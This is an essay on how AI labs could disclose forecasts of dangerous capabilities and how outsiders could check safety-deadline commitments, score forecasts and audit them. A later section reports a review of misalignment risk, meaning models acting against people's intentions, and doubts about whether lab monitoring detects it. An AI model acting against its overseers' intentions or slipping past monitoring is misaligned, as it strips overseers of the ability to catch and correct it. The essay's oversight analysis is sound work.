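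The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors focus on whether shared information is commercially sensitive and whether it reduces uncertainty about what rivals will do. They set no fixed number of contributors and no fixed age for data. Combined figures are much safer if nobody can easily trace them to one company. The guidelines also suggest protections such as having an independent trustee receive the data.

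In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for colluding on prices and on when to introduce technology for cleaner engines. Agreeing on timing goes well beyond reporting a forecast to a trustee. Still, a lab's lawyers would notice that the case involved rivals discussing when a technology for meeting environmental rules would arrive.

The Code of Practice allows joint forecasts, and the Commission both supervises the Code and enforces EU competition law. The Commission would find it awkward to punish companies for a forecast its own AI Office had encouraged. But the Code is voluntary, so companies can't argue that the law forced them to exchange anything. They would be wise to share only the information needed for the forecast, and to leave out release dates and plans for buying chips.

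None of this is a strong objection to a company publishing its own forecast, because the company decides alone and customers see the date at the same time as rivals. But the wording matters. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told stock analysts on a call how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though anyone could listen to the call. "We expect automated research in 2029" is an ordinary forecast, but "We will hold off until 2029 if the other labs do the same" is much closer to what Valassis said. Northgate's lawyers would want the company to say that to the government instead.

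## Ways to disclose without publishing everything

Northgate's lawyers might go further and advise it to give its expected dates only to the government. That is one of six ways to disclose a forecast without making all of it public at once. Northgate could also pool its forecast with other labs' forecasts, publish a rough range, publish after a delay, seal the forecast now and reveal it later, or publish only when a specified event occurs.

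### Telling only a government

Companies that follow the Code of Practice already share their estimates privately with the AI Office. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could share before it trains a frontier model, either publicly or only with trusted actors such as its home government. They are the training dates, computing power, data, expected capability and whether it approaches a danger threshold, the plan for monitoring the model during training, the data center's location, the security measures, and who will test the model and for how long.

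Belfield divides some of these items between the public and the government. The company would tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details only to the government. The testers' names could be public, since companies usually publish them after training anyway. For training dates, computing power and expected capability, Belfield says only that rivals could learn something, that the public would benefit, and that these effects "must be weighed." Expected capability is the item closest to a timeline assumption, so the scheme leaves open whether companies should publish their timelines.

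Disclosing training plans to the government gives officials a way to test what a company tells them. More computing power, more data and longer training usually produce a more capable model. If Northgate told the government that its next model would be about as capable as the last one, but planned to use ten times the computing power, officials would have good reason to ask why it needed so much more.

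Reports on individual training runs come late, though. Northgate takes four months to train a model, so a report at the start of training would give about four months' notice of a new capability. A testing institute could schedule its staff in that time, but Northgate couldn't complete an 18-month security upgrade. The government would also need forecasts for models that Northgate hasn't started training.

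If a company tells only a government, its rivals won't learn the date unless someone leaks it. But many of the groups Belfield wants to warn, including schools, job centers and retraining providers, won't learn it either.

### Averaging several labs' forecasts

The Code's Signatory Taskforce has discussed anonymized joint forecasts. Publishing an average is easier to defend under competition law than exchanging figures with company names attached, but it can hide the individual forecast that people most need to see.

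Suppose five labs put their chances of reaching a dangerous threshold within a year at 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 32%. Someone preparing for the capability wants to know the chance that at least one lab gets there, which is much higher. If the outcomes are as closely linked as possible, the less likely labs succeed only when the most likely one does, and the chance is 60%. If the outcomes are independent, it is

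1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.88, or about 88%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because labs share suppliers and learn from each other's research but also make their own discoveries. Five labs that each gave 32% would have the same mean and a different range:

| | Labs at 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10% | Five labs at 32% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | 32% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds, outcomes closely linked | 60% | 32% |
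| Chance that at least one succeeds, outcomes independent | 88% | 85% |

The mean can also stay the same while the danger grows. If the leading lab rises from 60% to 80% and the second falls from 40% to 20%, the mean is still 32%.

Rivals can learn more from the average than the public can. If five labs' forecasts average 32%, a lab that gave 10% can subtract its own figure and work out that the other four average 37.5%. If the leading lab then drops out and the others keep their forecasts, the average falls to 25%, and anyone can calculate that the missing forecast was 60%.

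The Federal Reserve has published this kind of summary since 2007. It gives economic projections from the officials who attend the Fed's interest-rate meetings, currently 19 when every seat is filled, without identifying who made each one. Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, criticizes the format, which the Fed introduced while he was its chair. The summary shows almost none of the assumptions behind the projections, and one or two people can move the median. The Fed also takes the median of each variable separately, which can obscure how the variables fit together.

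Publishing only industry medians could hide a lab whose safeguards will be late. Suppose three labs expect a capability in 2027, 2029 and 2031, and expect their safeguards to be ready in 2029, 2028 and 2027. The median capability date is 2029 and the median safeguard date is 2028, so the industry seems to be a year ahead, but the first lab's safeguards would be ready two years after the capability.

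The Fed plots every official's interest rate projection as an anonymous dot. Bernanke likes the dots because they show how much people disagree, and he would add them for the other variables. Five dots from AI labs would show that somebody had said 60%, which the mean hides. But they would be much less anonymous than the Fed's 19, since most people in the industry could guess who the leader was.

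A better joint question might be "What is the chance that any lab reaches this threshold within a year?" Each lab would answer for the whole industry, so the average of their answers would be an estimate of that chance. But the labs would know less about their rivals than about themselves, and readers couldn't tell from the average whether a particular lab's safeguards fit its own expectations.

### Publishing a rough range

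Northgate could publish only a broad range for when it expects the capability, such as under one year, one to three years, or more than three years. Its forecasters' 10% date, March 2028, is 15 months away and their 50% date, June 2029, is 30 months away, so both fall in the middle range. An 18-month upgrade started now would finish three months after the first date but a year before the second, so a reader who saw only the range couldn't judge whether the upgrade would be ready in time.

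Ranges also make some changes look bigger than they are and hide others. If Northgate's middle estimate fell from 37 months to 35, it would move into a more alarming range. If it then fell from 35 months to 13, the published range would stay the same. A company whose estimate is near a boundary also has a reason to round it into whichever range suits the company.

Northgate could choose more useful ranges by basing them on how long its safeguards take to build. It might publish whether the chance of the capability arriving within 18 months is below 10%, 10% to 30%, 30% to 60%, or higher. If the probability rises evenly between its two dates, the chance is about 18%, so Northgate would report 10% to 30%. Readers would then know roughly how much risk Northgate was taking if it started the upgrade today. Rivals would learn that too, but they couldn't follow small quarterly changes in its research.

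### Publishing after a delay

The Fed's staff prepare a detailed economic forecast before each interest-rate meeting, and the Fed keeps it confidential for about five years. Economists can then study how accurate the forecasts were, as Chang and Hanson did in *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee* (2015), but the release comes too late for people who had to plan for the economy at the time.

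A five-year delay would be far too long for AI. Northgate's December 2026 forecast would come out in December 2031, two and a half years after its middle estimate of when the capability would arrive. With a one-year delay, readers would see the forecast three months before the date by which Northgate gave the capability a 10% chance of arriving. With a six-month delay they would see it nine months before that date, and with a three-month delay, a year before.

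A delay of a few months therefore seems about right for the probabilities, at least at the present pace of progress. If progress became twice as fast, the 15 months would shrink to seven and a half, and a six-month delay would leave readers about six weeks. A company could avoid this by shortening the delay as its 10% date approaches, for instance by never waiting more than a quarter of the time left.

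The reasoning behind the probabilities could stay private for longer, perhaps two years, because it would help rivals more than the probabilities themselves would. The Federal Reserve already withholds some kinds of information longer than others, according to its *Transcripts and other historical materials*. It publishes officials' anonymous projections on the day of the meeting and the minutes three weeks later. It now waits five years to reveal who made each projection.

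Bernanke wants the Fed to publish its staff forecast every quarter instead of delaying its release. Some staff worry that this would make them less frank with the officials they advise. Bernanke answers that the Fed could publish the main forecast and keep sensitive "what if" scenarios private. Most other major central banks publish a forecast promptly, and the Bank of England kept doing so before the 2016 Brexit vote. That suggests central banks can keep forecasting when they publish the results, although it doesn't show how frank their staff are. In an AI company, managers might move their real worries into the private scenarios and leave the published forecast bland.

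The Fed itself may soon publish less. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, announced in June that a task force would consider changes to officials' projections (Fortune, 2026). He expected its recommendations by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

On June 29, 2015, the Fed accidentally published the staff forecasts for its June meeting early, in a package of computer files it posted online. Nobody at the Fed noticed for about three weeks, according to Fox Business' *Fed Forecasts Leaked 5 Years Early*, so any reaction in that time was too small to alert it. On July 24 the Fed announced the mistake and released a table of the projections. That evening the Federal Reserve (2015) issued a second table because some entries in the first differed from what the staff had prepared, and outsiders had to rely on the Fed to tell them which version was the original.

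### Sealing a forecast

A company can remove that kind of doubt with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, a sort of fingerprint. If someone changes even a comma in the file, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a good function nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the text. Northgate could seal a forecast in four steps:

1. It writes down the forecast, with the date and a definition of the capability.
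2. It adds a long random string to the file and keeps the whole file secret.
3. It runs the file through a hash function and publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later alter, such as a newspaper.
4. On a date it has promised in advance, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that the fingerprint matches.

The random string stops rivals from guessing the forecast. Suppose labs used a standard form with three dates, for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, each in a different month of the next ten years. Only 280,840 forecasts would be possible (120 × 119 × 118 ÷ 6), and a laptop could fingerprint them all in seconds and find the one that matched. With a long enough random string in the file, no computer could try every possibility.

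Anthropic (2026) already seals information this way, but for software flaws rather than forecasts. When its models find a security flaw in widely used software, it publishes a fingerprint of the details, then reveals the details once the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. By November 2 its public ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries and never removes a fingerprint, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

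The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the fingerprint. If forecasts were handled the same way, a company could write a prediction after the event and date it before, so an outsider should record when each fingerprint appears.

The company also has to publish the sealed file on time. Anthropic normally aims to publish details of vulnerabilities within 90 days, but its policy allows extensions and exceptions. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were past the 90 days and still sealed. There can be good reasons to delay publishing a software flaw, but a company would also be tempted to find reasons to delay publishing an embarrassing forecast. It should therefore give a copy of the file to a trustee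 who will publish it on the promised date.

If the fingerprints match, the company hasn't altered the forecast since it published the fingerprint. A match doesn't prove that anyone at the company believed or used the forecast. Northgate could publish the fingerprint of a bland forecast while its security team worked from a more candid one.

Northgate could also seal several forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Suppose it publishes four fingerprints in four different places, for files that predict 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030. If the capability arrives in 2029, Northgate can open only the third file and appear to have forecast the date correctly. With a weak hash function, a single fingerprint could match all four files. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced a year before the vote that they had sealed a correct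 prediction. They had prepared 12 files, each naming a different winner, and used a PlayStation 3 to help give all 12 the same MD5 fingerprint, to show that people should stop using MD5.

Nobody knows how to do this with modern functions such as SHA-3, which Anthropic uses. To prevent the trick with several fingerprints, a company could promise to publish exactly one each quarter, in one official place, and open every one.

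To show that it used the forecast, Northgate could give the AI Office a copy on the day it sealed the file. The office could compare the forecast with the security team's schedule, and the public could later confirm that the office had seen the same text. *AUDIT* (2018) uses cryptography in a similar way to make court surveillance orders accountable while keeping them secret.

Cryptographers can also prove some facts about sealed information without opening it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) describes how an organization could prove that it had followed a rule announced in advance while keeping parts of the process secret. Northgate might prove that its sealed safeguard deadline falls before its sealed 10% date, without revealing either. But the proof would not show whether Northgate had entered those dates honestly.

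### Publishing when something happens

A company could instead publish when a particular event occurs, most obviously the release of a new model, because labs already publish safety reports then. But staff are usually in a hurry before a release and are likely to do a rushed, poor job of anything that could delay it. A rule tied to general releases could also leave the public without a new forecast during a pause like Anthropic's, and it would give companies a small extra reason not to release their best models.

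Companies could avoid most of this by publishing every quarter, whether or not they had released anything, and more often if progress sped up.

The event could also be a change in the forecast, which would give more warning than announcing capabilities once they appear, as Ball and Kokotajlo propose. Suppose Northgate promises to publish at the first quarterly review when its forecasters see more than a 25% chance of the capability arriving within 12 months. If they don't change their minds and the probability rises evenly between the dates in their forecast, Northgate would publish in December 2027. An 18-month upgrade that began then would finish in June 2029, by which time the forecasters give even odds that the capability will have arrived. With an 18-month window instead of 12, Northgate would publish in June 2027. The window therefore has to be at least as long as the slowest important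 safeguard takes to build.

Until then, everyone could infer from Northgate's silence that it saw a chance of 25% or less, and management would have a reason to keep its estimate at 24%. Sealed quarterly forecasts would help, because readers could later open them and see how long the estimate had stayed just under 25%.

Several of these designs work well together. Northgate could give the full forecast to a regulator, publish a rough probability range every quarter, and seal the full text for release a year later. The table below covers each design separately.

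| Design | What the public learns | What rivals learn | What people can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The regulator can check the forecast's accuracy and the company's plans, but the public can't |
| Average of several labs | The typical forecast, but not the leader's | The same, and contributors can subtract their own figures | How accurate the group was, but not any one lab |
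| Rough range | Roughly how soon or how likely | The same | Whether the range was right, but not small revisions |
| Delay of a few months | The full forecast, slightly out of date | The same | The forecast's accuracy and how it changed |
| Sealed forecast | Nothing until the company reveals it | Nothing until the company reveals it | That the text is unchanged, and how accurate it was if the company opens every seal |
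| Publication after an event | That the event hasn't happened, then the forecast | The same | Whether the warning came early enough, and whether it was overdue if someone kept the earlier forecasts |

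## How to check commitments against stated dates

If a company publishes both the date it expects a danger and the deadlines for its safeguards, a reader can check at once whether the safeguards are due before the danger is expected. This check doesn't test whether the forecast is right, which nobody can score until the event happens or the date passes.

### The calculation

The check has five steps:

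1. Choose one capability, and write down the company's date for it and whether that date is a forecast, a target or a planning assumption.
2. List every safeguard the company has promised for that capability, with its deadline and the company's definition of finished.
3. Look up how late the company finished earlier safety goals, and use that to estimate how late these could be.
4. Calculate the slack, which is the time between the safeguard being ready and the capability arriving.
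5. Compare the deadline with the people and money the company has assigned to the work.

The fourth step is a subtraction:

slack = expected arrival − (deadline + expected slippage)

Slack is negative when the capability arrives before the safeguard. The invented company Northgate says its security upgrade will be ready in September 2028. Its security team prepares for the capability to arrive in March 2028, which gives a slack of minus six months. Its forecasters' middle estimate is June 2029, which gives plus nine. If Northgate's projects usually finish three months late, the figures become minus nine and plus six.

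The fifth step can show that a deadline is unrealistic whatever the arrival date. Suppose the upgrade needs 60 person-years of work and Northgate put 30 people on it in December 2026. They will need two years and finish in December 2028, three months after the deadline. A reader shouldn't then add the usual three-month delay, because understaffing may be the usual cause of that delay.

### Anthropic's roadmap

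Among the leading labs, only Anthropic has published both a capability date and deadlines for a list of safeguards. In its May 2026 roadmap, all seven goals except the broad security upgrade were due by January 1, 2027.

The table below uses the newest version, from October 19, and the company's archive of earlier goals. Anthropic's "early 2027" could mean any day from January to March, so the table gives the slack for both ends of that period.

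| Safeguard | First deadline | Position in October 2026 | Slack to January 1, 2027 | Slack to March 31, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy plan for governments | July 1, 2026 | Done by July 8 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Two security experiments | May 15 and September 30, 2026 | Broadly done by September 30 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | January 1, 2027 | Done on October 6 | 3 months | 6 months |
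| Model audits and related measures | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired | Unclear | Unclear |
| Automated misuse investigations | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due | None | 3 months |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due | None | 3 months |
| Broad security upgrade | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due | −6 months | −3 months |

If automated research arrives in early 2027, the security upgrade will be three to six months late. The delay matters because the upgrade protects against theft and tampering, and a model that can do research is a valuable target. Two facts make the delay less worrying. Early 2027 is only the earliest plausible date, and Anthropic expects to finish a good part of the upgrade before the deadline.

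The roadmap has existed only since February 2026, so there are few missed deadlines to learn from. Anthropic finished the automated attack system early. It recorded the policy plan as complete a week after the deadline, though it may have finished the work sooner.

The big exception is the first phase of the experiment on isolated research environments. On April 2, Anthropic set a deadline of May 15 for this phase, then moved it to September 30, so work planned for six weeks took six months. But Anthropic had said in February that each experiment should answer its main questions within six months, and September 30 was just inside that limit.

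If the security upgrade slipped by the same 138 days, it would be ready in mid-November 2027. The same delay would push the two January goals to mid-May, too late for any reading of "early 2027." One postponed experiment is weak evidence that this will happen, but the two January goals have no slack, so even a short delay would push them past January 1.

Anthropic postponed the first phase to speed up the security upgrade, which it thought would do more for safety, but in October the upgrade's deadline was still July 1, 2027. By then Anthropic had also added the physical security of its data centers and the security of its computing platforms to the goal, because it was building more of its own data centers. The extra effort may have gotten much of the work done earlier, or it may have gone into the added areas. Readers would need two or three intermediate deadlines, as well as the final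 one, to tell which happened.

The check works less well for isolated networks, because Anthropic has no deadline for moving to them. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, or by sometime between May 2027 and May 2028. If the move takes until May 2028 and research is automated by the end of March 2027, the move will come more than a year after the automation.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments, examined the systems that would take longest to change, and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future." It had done little on the corresponding physical security. The first phase was also supposed to include a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, which an outsider would need to calculate the slack, but Anthropic gave neither figure in its October update.

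The arrival date used can matter more than delays in meeting the commitments. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. Counting from that day, the security upgrade will be almost eight months late and the two January goals about seven weeks late. This count is probably too harsh, because Anthropic based its statement partly on models it expects to build. But the October roadmap came before both statements, so readers don't know whether the company still thinks July 2027 is soon enough.

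Readers who distrust the company's date can use someone else's. Mowshowitz wrote on November 9 that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If it arrived after a full year, the upgrade would be ready about four months earlier, and a 138-day delay would use up that margin.

### Changes in what counts as finished

A company can meet a deadline by changing what it has to finish, so a reader also has to compare the wording of each version of the commitment. Anthropic's security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The company could meet that goal on time with the hardest few unfinished, and those may be the ones that matter most against a skilled attacker.

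The monitoring goal has a similar problem. Its title is "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state," and Anthropic could honestly say on January 1 that it had moved toward one. But Anthropic's list of what it expects to have by early 2027 refers to "achieving" that state.

The same list still includes systematic audits and other measures for upholding Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic retired the goal behind that item on October 19. It had kept the constitution up to date and run the audits, but had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but readers still can't tell what Anthropic now expects to have in place by early 2027.

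In an earlier case, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before putting it into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the revision, it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic considered the revision minor and recorded it publicly, but someone who checked only whether the standard was in place by the release would have missed the change.

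Anthropic also disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. A model tested that way may be closer to a threshold than its score suggests, so the real slack may be shorter than the calculated slack.

A plan can pass this check and still list the wrong safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that none of the safeguards Anthropic lists for automated research addresses the main danger, which is that the models' abilities could suddenly grow much faster than anyone can manage. If that is right, Anthropic could finish the whole list by December and still be unprepared for such a jump.

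### Outside assessments

Zach Stein-Perlman's criticism of Anthropic's security plans was a simple consistency check. The company's chief executive had given an arrival date, but Stein-Perlman had no security deadline to compare it with. Anthropic has since published one, so anyone can now calculate the gap between the two dates. Part of his criticism still applies, because Anthropic gives no date for reaching SL4, the security level it recommends for automated research.

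The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. In July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. It received a B− for its safety framework but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for preventing extreme outcomes such as losing control of AI.

None of the 37 indicators measures whether a company's safeguards will be ready by the date it expects to need them, so a company could score well with negative slack. The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. If a company has no such promise and its safeguard is late, it may go ahead without the safeguard instead of pausing.

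In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

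An argument like that stops holding as models improve, and a company needs a capability forecast to estimate when. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale, in which case the argument could fail with little warning.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Private examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could therefore meet the January 1 deadline for its monitoring goal and still have monitoring that misses things.

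The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. Its feedback led only to minor changes. The power to block a bad review gives a company more control than most readers would want, even if the company never uses that power.

More access seems to have helped METR reach firmer conclusions. In its original review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) did not think the company had adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Access can't explain the whole change, because the two reviews covered different reports and different models.

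### What spending shows about belief

If a company says a danger is near but spends as if it were far off, outsiders have reason to doubt either the date or the plan. The reverse can happen too. But most of the spending outsiders can see is on computing power, and that spending is hard to interpret.

According to Fortune, Anthropic's November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take 13 years to bring in enough revenue to cover the commitments, but if revenue kept growing about 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would take less than two. The commitments therefore suggest that Anthropic expects its business to grow very quickly. They don't show when it expects automated research, since strong demand for products like today's could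 justify much of the spending.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained why a company that expects powerful AI soon might still hold back on buying computing power. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he was about 90% confident that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power, Amodei answered that customers take time to adopt even a very good product, while a company has to order data centers a year or two ahead. He said that if Anthropic ordered enough for a trillion dollars in revenue and the growth came a year late, it could go bankrupt.

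Suppose Northgate has to order its computing power for 2028 now. If powerful AI arrives and customers adopt it in time, they will want $100 billion worth of Northgate's services that year. Otherwise they will want $30 billion worth.

| Northgate's order | Result if the revenue comes in time | Result if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion, enough to serve $30 billion in sales | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit |
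| $90 billion, enough to serve $100 billion in sales | $10 billion profit | $60 billion loss |

At even odds, the large order loses $25 billion on average. Northgate would need to be about 93% sure of the early revenue for the large order to beat the small one. It could therefore place a modest order and still sincerely believe that powerful AI is probably two years away.

Amodei's argument works for computing power, but it doesn't justify waiting on safety. A company that buys too many chips may fail, while one that finishes a security upgrade two years early has mostly spent the money sooner. So a company can reasonably assume powerful AI will arrive late when it buys chips and early when it builds safeguards. A company that bought chips as if powerful AI were two years away, but scheduled its security as if it were five, would need to explain why.

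Safety spending would be better evidence, but outsiders see little of it. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team showed that a pledge isn't enough without a record of what the team receives. The closest public evidence from Anthropic is its decision in May to move people from an experiment on extreme security to the broader upgrade. This suggests the company wanted ordinary improvements sooner than protection against the best attackers, which fits a near date better than a distant one. But the company didn't say how many people it moved, so a reader can't complete the fifth step of the check.

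### How to score a forecast

Once an outcome is known, readers can test the date itself. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a scoring rule that forecasters still use:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

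Suppose Northgate estimates a 10% chance that the capability will arrive by March 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2029, while an outside institute estimates 60% and 90% for the same dates. Suppose also that the capability arrives in January 2029.

| Forecaster | Score for March 2028 (not arrived) | Score for June 2029 (arrived) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.13 |
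| Institute | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.185 |

Northgate does better here, but if the capability had arrived in February 2028, Northgate would have scored 0.81 on the first forecast and the institute only 0.16. Those scores alone would not show that Northgate had been wrong or dishonest.

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one early arrival is a reason to trust Northgate's 10% forecast less, but it doesn't refute it. Suppose a reader had been 90% sure that Northgate's 10% was right and 10% sure that the institute's 60% was. After the early arrival, the weights become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Northgate and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the institute. The reader should still be 0.09 / 0.15 = 60% sure of Northgate's figure.

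Several surprises would be much stronger evidence than one. If Northgate gave ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and three or more happened, its estimates would look too low, because that would occur only about 7% of the time if they were right. But AI capabilities are related. If research speeds up, several will probably arrive early together, so ten forecasts from one lab may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

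The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Northgate believes the probability is 30% and says so, it can expect a score of 0.21. If it says 10% to reassure people, it can expect a worse score of 0.25. That penalty is small compared with how much a reassuring date might benefit the company, so a score works best alongside other checks.

### How past forecasts have done

In the broadest recent test, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events) expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress, and were the only group to do so.

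Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This supports publication, because it suggests that company leaders know something outsiders don't. Over those 18 months, a reader preparing for a new capability would have done better using the companies' dates, moved slightly later, than relying on superforecasters. But all the forecasts covered the same boom, and leaders who are always optimistic would have looked less accurate if progress had been slow. Revenue and test scores are also easier to predict and check than the arrival of a dangerous ability.

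Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the White House is one of the few company forecasts specific enough to try to score. It predicted powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a window that still had a few months to run at the start of December 2026. The systems it described would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use all the ordinary software interfaces available to a person working at a computer, work on their own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment.

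The forecast already looks better than many people expected, at least for mathematics. But Anthropic didn't say who would decide whether a system meets the "most disciplines" standard. It also didn't give a probability, so readers who score the forecast have to guess what "we expect" meant. If the date passes without such a system, the Brier score is 0.36 if they guess 60% and 0.81 if they guess 90%.

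OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had met its research-intern target is even harder to score, because outsiders had no definition to test it against. Unlike a weather forecaster, OpenAI could also influence the outcome by putting more people and computing power into meeting the target. A company could fix the lack of a definition by publishing the test beforehand and letting an outside evaluator decide whether it had passed.

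Anthropic also rated its confidence in meeting its own goals, and a few of those ratings can be compared with the results. It was highly confident that it would produce a data retention report and start its security experiments, and it did both roughly on time. The automated attack system, a moderate-confidence goal, beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Research on the models' inner workings, also rated moderate, became an important part of the audits, while some of the other testing fell short.

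The goals Anthropic was less sure of did at least as well as the ones it was confident about. Anthropic may be too modest, or it may have set some easy goals, but there are too few results to tell. Anthropic also judged its own success. A company that is good at estimating how long its own projects will take may still be poor at predicting when a model will gain a new ability.

### What an auditor could confirm

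Waiting for outcomes is slow, and some of those outcomes are dangers that nobody wants to see happen. An auditor could partly check a forecast much earlier, as accountants already do for financial forecasts under the international standard ISAE 3400.

The standard separates forecasts, which rest on what management expects to happen, from projections, which rest partly on hypothetical assumptions. A bank stress test is closer to a projection. For a forecast, the auditor gathers evidence on several points:

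- whether management's assumptions are reasonable enough to use
- whether the company calculated the forecast properly from those assumptions
- whether it disclosed all the important ones
- whether it prepared the forecast on the same basis as its past accounts

The auditor then gives an opinion on the calculations and presentation. The auditor gives less assurance about the assumptions, saying only that nothing has come to light to suggest that they are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The auditor doesn't confirm that the forecast will come true, and normally warns in the report that actual results are likely to differ.

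This kind of audit could confirm that Northgate calculated its 10% and 50% dates from the assumptions it disclosed. With a slightly wider brief, the auditor could also confirm that Northgate's security team and finance department use its published dates, and that 30 people are working on the upgrade. That would address the worry that a company keeps one forecast for the public and another for itself, and it would supply the staffing figures that outsiders lack. The auditor could do most of this without publishing Northgate's research plans.

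ISAE 3400 is an imperfect fit because it covers financial information and excludes forecasts stated only in general or narrative terms. A forecast such as "plausible, as soon as early 2027" would be a poor candidate even if it were financial. An auditor could work under ISAE 3000, a more general standard for non-financial information, and borrow the procedures from ISAE 3400.

The assumptions are harder to check. An accountant can compare a sales forecast with years of sales, but an auditor of a forecast about automated research would need people who can judge whether a trend in test scores will continue. Even METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of Anthropic's private evidence, so an auditor's statement that "nothing has come to light" would be weak assurance.

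Evaluators may depend on the companies that pay them, as auditors do. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would fund them, what they could see and how to protect their independence.
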